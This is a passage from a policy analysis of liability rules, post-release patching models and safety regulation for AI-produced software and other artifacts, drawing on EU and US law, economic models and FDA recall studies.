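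4. It sends the final report within 14 days of the first fix or workaround becoming available.

Homeowners can claim compensation for the water damage. The firm owes them no less because attackers helped cause it, though an owner who ignored the fix might get less. The hotel is a business, so it can't claim under the directive and would have to rely on its contract or other national law.

A small firm may not have enough money to compensate everyone its product harms. The directive doesn't require insurance, and a firm with €50,000 in assets has little more to lose from causing €2 million of harm than from causing €50,000. If AI lets very small firms release products that used to need a large team, liability may give many makers too little reason to be careful.

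### What the coding model's maker owes

The model's maker probably has no duty to repair the controller, because the heating firm sells it under its own name. If the maker's coding tool runs on developers' computers, the tool is itself a product under the Cyber Resilience Act, and the maker must fix vulnerabilities in the tool. The Commission's guidance also covers selling source code commercially. Someone could argue that paid access to a model is a way of doing this, but the argument is untested.

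Homeowners might try to claim from the model's maker under the Product Liability Directive. They could argue that the generated code was a defective component, but the maker would reply that the European Union excludes "the mere source code of software" because it counts as information. They could instead argue that the model itself was defective, since providers of AI systems count as manufacturers. They would then have to show that the model was less safe than a coding model should be, and that its mistake caused the damage even though the firm could have reviewed the code.

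The AI Act also requires makers of the most capable general-purpose models to track and report serious incidents, which can include serious damage to property. It is unclear whether this requirement covers damage from an ordinary program that a model wrote months earlier.

The firm could try to recover its costs from the model's maker, but their contract may limit this. The directive stops companies from using a contract to limit what they owe an injured person, but it doesn't stop them from limiting what they owe each other.

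The larger gap is that no one has a clear duty to warn the model's other customers. The firm must tell its users and the authorities, but it probably doesn't have to tell the model's maker. Even if the maker found out, no rule clearly requires it to search its logs for other customers who received the same faulty check. A duty to accept reports of faults and pass on warnings would be much narrower than full liability for generated code, but it would require the maker to keep logs that many customers would rather it deleted.

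### The United States

The US government used to require federal agencies that bought software to obtain a signed form stating that the producer followed certain secure development practices (Inside Government Contracts, *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement*, 2026).

The White House budget office dropped that requirement on January 23, 2026. *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*, by the office's director, Vought (2026), lets each agency decide what assurance it needs. Agencies must still keep a complete inventory of their software and hardware. They may, but need not, keep using the form or write contracts that require suppliers to provide an SBOM on request.

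Some industries have much stronger rules. A carmaker that finds a safety defect must tell NHTSA, the road safety regulator, within five working days. It must also notify owners and offer a free remedy, and NHTSA can order a recall if it refuses. A medical device maker generally has ten working days to report a repair or removal it starts to reduce a health risk, and the Food and Drug Administration can order a recall in serious cases. Since 2023, makers seeking approval for a new internet-connected device have also had to submit an SBOM and a plan for handling vulnerabilities.

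These rules cover software in the product, including an AI-written braking program, regardless of who wrote it. No comparable regulator oversees an AI-written accounting program, so its users would have to rely mostly on contracts, consumer protection law and state liability law. US courts have disagreed on whether software counts as a product.

### Objections to the burden

Vought called the old federal rules "unproven and burdensome" and argued that they favoured compliance over real investment in security. "Unproven" is fair for SBOMs, because there is little evidence for them, but "burdensome" is more debatable. Lipner, in *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation*, writes that SAFECode, an industry group for software security, did not find the attestation form especially burdensome. Its main complaint was that the form covered too few of the recommended practices. But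 Lipner was describing companies with mature security programs, which a firm of 12 people may not have.

The cost is harder on small firms because much of it is fixed. A security process that costs €100,000 a year adds €100 per customer for a firm with 1,000 customers, but only 10 cents for one with a million. The Cyber Resilience Act offers some relief by requiring authorities to consider a firm's size when they set fines and by allowing self-assessment for most products. Small firms must still find and fix the flaws in their products.

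Open-source developers feared that the EU's Cyber Resilience Act would burden volunteers. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance* reports that an industry coalition was concerned that the definition of open-source software was too narrow. In response, the Commission clarified that common ways of sharing code between projects can qualify. Its guidance isn't legally binding, as Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) notes, though national authorities are likely to follow it.

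Security experts also objected to the 24-hour deadline while the EU was negotiating the Act. They warned that a central store of unpatched flaws would attract spies and criminals. The final text lets response teams delay sharing a report in exceptional cases, and the reporting duty covers only flaws that attackers already use. This is a reasonable compromise because those flaws already put users in danger, but a leak could still help more attackers exploit a flaw before a fix is ready.

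Others worry that the Act demands too little. Kemper, in *Bad vibes for vibe coding*, notes that most manufacturers will assess their own products and could also have an AI model write the risk assessment and other documents. Insecure software might then look compliant until it causes damage, which would leave liability as the main remedy. That remedy would be limited, because a manufacturer whose product leaks customers' data or shuts down a business would owe nothing under the directive.

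## How much risk do post-release measures recover?

The recovered share is the fraction of expected harm from escaped flaws that post-release measures prevent. No published study seems to have measured it for AI-produced code or designs, so any figure has to be an estimate.

In a simple model, post-release measures recover about 95% of the risk from a flawed app on its maker's own servers, and about 77% of the risk from a flawed library inside other companies' programs, if somebody finds the flaw within three months. For the library, the share falls to about a third if detection takes years or attacks peak just after the flaw becomes public. The share is close to zero for an organism that escapes and spreads.

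### A simple model

Suppose a flaw does the same amount of harm every day on each copy that still has it. Five numbers then determine how much harm remains:

- **L** is the program's lifetime in days.
- **D** is the detection time, from release until someone who can act knows of the flaw.
- **R** is the number of days from detection to a fix.
- **T** is the half-life of uptake. Of the copies that will eventually get the fix, half of those still waiting receive it every T days.
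- **u** is the share of copies that never get the fix.

Every copy is exposed for the first D + R days. After that, a share u stays exposed for the remaining L − D − R days. The other copies wait T/ln 2 days on average, or about 1.44 × T. The share of harm that remains is therefore about

[D + R + (1 − u)T/ln 2 + u(L − D − R)] / L

With a lifetime of five years (L = 1,825 days), D = 90, R = 10, T = 43 and u = 0.16, the average copy is exposed for 100 days before the fix exists. Slow uptake adds 52 days and copies that never get the fix add 276, for a total of 428 days out of 1,825. About 23% of the harm therefore remains, and the recovered share is about 77%.

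These inputs are illustrative. The 43 days and the 16% come from Verizon's patching data, which describe organisations rather than individual copies. The other three are round numbers.

The copies that never get the fix matter more than the speed of patching. If every copy eventually got the fix, the share of risk recovered would be about 91%. Halving the fraction of copies that never get it (u) would raise the recovered share by about seven percentage points, while halving the patching time (T) would raise it by only about one and a half. Finding the flaw on the first day would raise it only to 81%. A maker in this position should spend its effort on reaching the owners who never update.

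Faulty fixes have the same effect as missing ones. If one fix in ten doesn't work and nobody notices, the share of copies that stay exposed rises from 16% to about 24%, and the recovered share falls to 69%.

The 90-day detection time is optimistic for a security vulnerability. If detection instead followed the exponential curve that Alexopoulos and colleagues found, with a mean of 1,501 days, the expected recovered share would be only about 33%, partly because about 30% of the flaws would go undetected for the program's whole life.

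Flaws that do visible harm every day are usually found much sooner, which is why Bishop and Bloomfield could put an upper bound on failures in ordinary use. The 33% figure is more realistic for harm that is hard to notice, such as a slow leak of customers' data.

### Attacks that follow disclosure

Many vulnerabilities do little harm until attackers learn of them. Suppose attacks begin on the day the fix comes out, and their number then halves every H days. The recovered share is

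(1 − u) × H/(H + T)

With H = 30 and the same uptake as before, this is 0.84 × 30/73, or about 35%. Most of the attacks come while many copies still lack the fix.

Patching speed now matters more than how many copies never get the fix. Halving T would raise the recovered share to 49%, while halving u would raise it only to 38%. If attacks began a week before the fix, which was Mandiant's average for 2025, the recovered share would fall to 29%.

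The formula compares patching with a case where attackers learn of the flaw and nobody patches. But attackers can learn of a flaw from the published fix itself. The 35% therefore overstates the benefit of finding and announcing a flaw that attackers would otherwise have missed.

### Harm that comes all at once

If a planted flaw is set to trigger in every copy on a set date, repairing a copy helps only if it happens before then. The share of risk recovered is the chance that detection, tracing and repair are finished by that date.

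Suppose the date is one year after release, and the flaw is as easy to find as the vulnerabilities that Alexopoulos and colleagues studied. The chance of finding it in time is about 22%. Some copies would get the fix only after the date, and others would never get it, so post-release measures would recover about 15% of the risk. The share would probably be lower for a carefully hidden flaw.

Post-release measures remove almost none of the risk if the first harmful event can't be undone and the harm then spreads by itself. If an escaped organism doubles in number every day, destroying 99% of the population would set it back by less than a week. A built-in control, such as dependence on an artificial nutrient, could help, but its makers have to add it before release.

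| Artifact | Pattern of harm | Main assumptions | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted app | Steady | Found after 90 days, and the maker repairs every copy a day later | About 95% |
| Library embedded in other programs | Steady | Found after 90 days, with a 43-day half-life and 16% never fixed | About 77% |
| Library embedded in other programs | Attacks peak at disclosure | Same uptake, and attacks halve every 30 days | About 35% |
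| Planted flaw | All copies at once, after a year | Same uptake, and as easy to find as an ordinary vulnerability | About 15% |
| Self-reproducing organism | One escape that spreads | No built-in control | Near zero |

An overall figure should weight flaws by the harm they could do. Suppose a company has nine flaws that would each do €1 million of harm and one that would do €91 million. If it recovers 90% of the harm from each small flaw and none from the large one, it recovers only about 8% of the total harm, despite doing well on nine flaws out of ten. This weighting matters because post-release measures do worst on planted flaws and organisms that spread, which could also do the most damage.

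### Adding the check before release

If the release gate misses a share m of the total risk, and post-release measures recover a share r of what it missed, the share of the total risk that remains is m(1 − r). For example, if the gate misses 10% and post-release measures recover 77% of that, about 2.3% of the original risk remains.

The product is correct only if r applies to the flaws that pre-release checks missed. Those flaws are usually harder to notice than the average flaw, and whatever caused the checks to miss them may also cause monitoring to miss them.

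Suppose a program starts with 100 flaws that would each do the same harm. Eighty cause visible errors, and 20 silently leak data. The gate catches 95% of the visible flaws and half of the silent ones, so 14 escape. Post-release measures then recover 90% of the harm from visible flaws and 10% of the harm from silent ones.

| | Visible flaws | Silent flaws | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the gate | 80 | 20 | 100 |
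| After the gate | 4 | 10 | 14 |
| Harm left after post-release measures, in flaws' worth | 0.4 | 9 | 9.4 |

Averaged over all 100 flaws, post-release measures would recover 74% of the harm. But 9.4% of the risk remains, because most of the flaws that escaped were silent. Using the 74% average would underestimate the remaining risk as 14% × 26%, or about 3.6%.

An accident can also disable several safeguards at once. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) describes how a US bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, in 1961 and released two nuclear bombs. One had four safety mechanisms. The fall disengaged one mechanism and the aircraft's break-up defeated two more, so only one switch prevented a detonation. If each mechanism had failed independently in one accident in 100, those three would have failed together in only one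 accident in a million.

A company creates a similar dependence if it uses one AI model to write its code, write the tests, review the changes and watch the logs. If the model doesn't recognise a kind of mistake, it may make that mistake in the code and then miss it in the other three steps. Using different tools and human reviewers would make the steps more independent, though people and tools can also miss the same problems. For instance, testers and monitoring staff may both look only for crashes.

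### Does trust in repair weaken the gate?

A company that expects to repair flaws later may check less carefully before release. Suppose its pre-release checks miss 10% of the risk and it has no post-release measures. It then adds monitoring and patching, which it expects to recover 77% of the missed risk, and speeds up its reviews, so the checks miss 30%. It expects the remaining risk to fall to about 7%. If the measures recover only 35%, the remaining risk instead doubles to about 20%.

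*Sell First, Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2006) gives an economic reason for this behaviour. Writing a patch costs about the same for a thousand customers as for a million, so a software maker with a large market has an incentive to release a buggier product early and patch it later. The maker of a physical product has to repair each copy. If their costs are comparable, a software monopolist releases a product with more bugs than a physical-product maker does, but also invests more in fixing them afterwards.

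Early release isn't always bad for society, because customers get the product sooner. In the same analysis, a software monopolist releases its product later, and with fewer bugs, than would be best for society. That conclusion is reasonable for bugs that mostly inconvenience customers, but much less convincing for flaws that harm third parties, such as patients whose records leak from a hospital's billing program.

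Good regulation after release can also discourage companies from looking for harm beforehand. *Regulation and responsible innovation* (Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, 2026) models a firm that can spend resources either on developing a product or on investigating its dangers. A regulator can investigate only once the product is on sale, and can fine the firm or ban the product if it has proof of harm. It can sometimes ban the product without proof.

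Figueroa and colleagues find that if the rules lead the regulator to act efficiently, the firm doesn't investigate at all. When the expected harm is moderate, the regulator allows products whose dangers are unknown, so discovering a danger would only get the firm fined. When the expected harm is large, the regulator bans such products. The firm could avoid a ban by proving how dangerous its product is, but the fine would then take all its profit.

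Their analysis mainly covers products that are hard to modify once the harm is known, such as asbestos, so it fits AI-designed organisms and materials better than software. A software maker could still have an incentive not to look for flaws if finding one creates duties it would not otherwise have.

Figueroa and colleagues find that checks before release and investigation afterwards substitute for each other when a product has little social value, but become complements as that value rises. Once that value exceeds the expected harm, the firm and the regulator both have less reason to investigate.

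### When a lighter gate makes sense

Releasing an artifact despite some doubts can be right if its maker can learn from its use and withdraw it. Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani (2018), in *Regulation with Experimentation*, model learning both before and after release. Before release, tests raise or lower the estimated chance that a product is good, until the firm either introduces it or gives up. After release, experience keeps changing the estimate, and the product is withdrawn if the estimate falls too low.

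Henry and colleagues conclude that regulators should be more lenient when a product would greatly benefit people other than its maker. During an epidemic, for example, they favour approving a vaccine earlier, learning more from its use and protecting its maker from lawsuits. If a product has few such benefits, they favour using liability to discourage firms from pursuing too many risky projects.

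Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, apply similar reasoning to AI systems. They propose that a regulator either allow a full release or first require a trial with a limited number of users. After the trial, the regulator would either allow a wider release or withdraw the system. Taxing the harm would not work as well, because developers may be more optimistic than the rest of society and the regulator can't observe what they believe.

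In one model, a trial with μ users produces useful information with probability (μ/κ)^α, where κ is the number of users needed to guarantee that information and α is below 1. If κ is 10,000 and α is 0.5, a trial with 2,500 users has a 50% chance of producing the information. Small trials can therefore be informative for their size, but only about harms that appear during the trial.

Guerreiro and colleagues find trials valuable when uncertainty is high and deployment is reversible. Deployment is reversible for a hosted app, but not for published code or a released organism. Other products fall in between because a regulator could withdraw them only at great expense. *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control* (Ottaviani and Wickelgren, 2024) studies that case and identifies when a regulator should commit in advance not to reopen its decision, which would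 leave it relying only on checks before release.

### Rules before harm and payment after it

Lawmakers can require checks before release, make companies pay for harm afterwards, or do both. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, published as an article in 1984, identifies four factors that should decide between them:

- whether companies or the regulator know more about the risk
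- whether companies could afford to pay for the harm
- how likely victims are to sue
- how much each system costs to run

Liability has an advantage over rules when companies know their own risks better than a regulator does. When companies could escape paying damages, rules have the advantage, because a required check applies even to a firm that is nearly bankrupt.

Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983) shows when to use liability and regulation together. For example, suppose a firm that spends x thousand euros on care has a 1/(1 + x) chance of causing an accident. An accident would do €100,000 of harm at firm A and €900,000 at firm B. The total cost of care and expected harm is lowest when firm A spends €9,000 on care and firm B spends €29,000.

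The regulator can't tell the firms apart, so it has to set one standard for both. If it uses only that standard, the best level is about €21,400, which is too much for A and too little for B. Under liability, each firm takes its own risk into account but discounts it by the chance that nobody sues. The table gives the total cost of care and expected harm for both firms.

| | Victims sue in 64% of cases | Victims sue in 16% of cases |
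|---|---|---|
| Liability only | €80,000 | €114,000 |
| Standard only | €87,400 | €87,400 |
| Both | €79,500 | €87,400 |

If victims usually sue, combining the standard with liability is best, and the regulator can lower the standard to €9,000. Firm B will spend €23,000 anyway because it could be sued, so the standard is needed only to make firm A spend enough. If victims rarely sue, liability would lead the firms to spend only €3,000 and €11,000. The regulator then has to keep the full standard, and adding liability makes no difference.

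AI-produced software is probably closer to the second case. Flaws may appear years after release, small makers may be unable to pay, and the EU's new liability rules don't cover leaked data or companies' own losses. These are reasons to require checks before release. Good records of who made an artifact would make successful claims more likely, which could give makers a stronger incentive to check it carefully before release.

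Shavell also considers a risk that the regulator understands better than the firms. An example could be a coding model that repeats the same mistake for thousands of customers, if they report it to one authority. Each firm would see only its own flaw and might underestimate the danger, but the regulator could require everyone to test for it.

Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen reach a similar conclusion for a different reason in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (1987; final version 1990). They consider negligence, under which a company pays only if a court decides that it took too little care, and the company doesn't know in advance how much care the court will demand.

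If the company is very unsure, it tends to take too little care, because extra care barely changes its chance of losing in court. If it is only slightly unsure, it may take too much, because a little extra care makes it much safer from lawsuits. A minimum standard helps in the first case and makes things worse in the second. When lawmakers use both a standard and liability, Kolstad and colleagues recommend setting the standard below the ideal level of care, since fear of lawsuits will raise care further. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998), commenting on the article, found that the argument needs one mild extra assumption.

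Courts have little experience with AI-written code, so companies are likely to be very unsure what care the law demands. Kolstad and colleagues favour using both rules and lawsuits in this situation. But they suggest relying on rules alone if a lawsuit has no chance of success, for instance because each victim loses too little to notice. Their argument applies less directly to the EU's Product Liability Directive, under which victims don't have to prove carelessness.

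Money can't fully compensate for some harms, such as death or serious injury. *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* (D'Antoni and Tabbach) finds that this can be another reason to combine safety rules with liability when potential victims can affect their own exposure. An AI-designed machine part that could injure its user may therefore need both safety rules and liability.

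### What happens after a drug is approved

New medicines face some of the strictest checks of any product, yet regulators often find further dangers after approval. Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017), in *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, followed the 222 new medicines that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved from 2001 to 2010. Of these, 71 (32%) later had a safety event. The median time from approval to the first event was 4.2 years.

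The FDA withdrew a medicine in only three of the 123 events. The rest were 61 new or stronger boxed warnings (the FDA's most prominent kind) and 59 safety announcements. A warning may prevent some harm, but doctors have to act on it, much as users have to install a patch. The study doesn't measure how much harm the warnings prevented.

Events were about 1.9 times as frequent for medicines that the FDA approved close to its deadline, and 2.2 times as frequent for those with accelerated approval, which can rest on less direct evidence of benefit. Rushed or lighter checks may have let more problems through, but these medicines could also have differed in other ways.

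A more recent study found events less often. *Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions* (Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues, 2026) examined 560 medicines approved from 2001 to 2019 and found that the FDA had taken safety actions on 130 of them (23.2%). The median follow-up was about 12 years in both studies.

Doernberg and colleagues mainly examined whether a 2007 law that expanded safety monitoring and let the FDA require new studies after approval had made a difference. After accounting for differences between the medicines, they found no statistically significant difference in the time to the first safety action. Among medicines with an action in their first five years, however, the median time fell from 3.1 to 1.8 years. The stronger powers may have helped the FDA act faster in some cases, but the evidence is mixed.

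Closer study after release seems to find more problems. Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues (2026), in *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, found later safety actions for 36 of 52 cancer drugs. The median time to the first action was 2.2 years. Safety actions occurred for 12 of the 13 drugs whose mandatory follow-up studies included a safety analysis, compared with 24 of the other 39, though the FDA may have asked for safety analyses mainly where it already had concerns.

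That overall rate of 69% isn't comparable with the 32% for medicines in general, because Mooghali and colleagues also counted ordinary new warnings in a drug's label. Their study also had no comparison group of cancer drugs with normal approval.

Regulators miss some dangers in medicines even after years of trials, so a test suite will probably miss some flaws in a program. The number of safety problems found after release doesn't show how well monitoring works, because nobody knows how many remain undiscovered. Software makers have an advantage over drug makers because they can fix a program without withdrawing it.

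### Recalls of AI-enabled medical devices

Medical devices that contain AI, such as software that checks scans for disease, are a closer comparison. Two recent studies counted recalls of these devices in the United States.

| | Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) | Ren, Fraser and Caiani (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Devices studied | 950 | 903 |
| Devices recalled | 60 (6.3%) | 43 (4.8%) |
| Timing | 43% of recalls came within a year of clearance | Median of 458 days from authorisation to recall |

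In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee and colleagues counted 182 recalls, with some devices recalled more than once. Errors in diagnosis or measurement accounted for 109 of them. The share of recalls in the first year was about twice the rate reported for all devices that reached the market by the same route, which doesn't require prior testing on patients.

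Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall. This supports the idea that weaker checks before release leave more problems to deal with afterwards. The evidence in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Fraser and Caiani) is less clear. The estimated recall rate was 39% higher for devices without information on clinical studies than for those with published studies, but the range of plausible values included zero difference.

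Devices can remain unrepaired after a recall starts. When Lee and colleagues ended their study, 108 of the 182 recalls (59%) were still open, 20 of them after more than three years. An open recall can include many devices that the maker has already repaired, so the 59% isn't the share of devices that remain faulty.

If detection took 458 days instead of 90 in the model of the embedded library, the recovered share would fall from 77% to about 60%. This comparison is only rough, because a recall can start well after someone first notices the problem, and makers may fix some software faults with updates that they don't label as recalls. These devices also contain AI, whereas an AI-written program may not, and no regulator collects failure reports for most AI-written programs.

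### Measuring the recovered share

Researchers can't measure the recovered share directly, because they can't observe how much harm the flaws would have done if nobody had responded. But they can measure some of the inputs. A company could put harmless test flaws into its own releases, without telling its monitoring staff, and record how long detection takes. It could also scan deployed copies to see how many have a fix after a month, a year and five years.

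The company should record the results separately for visible errors, silent leaks and flaws with a hidden trigger. An average over all the test flaws would depend on how many of each type the company planted.
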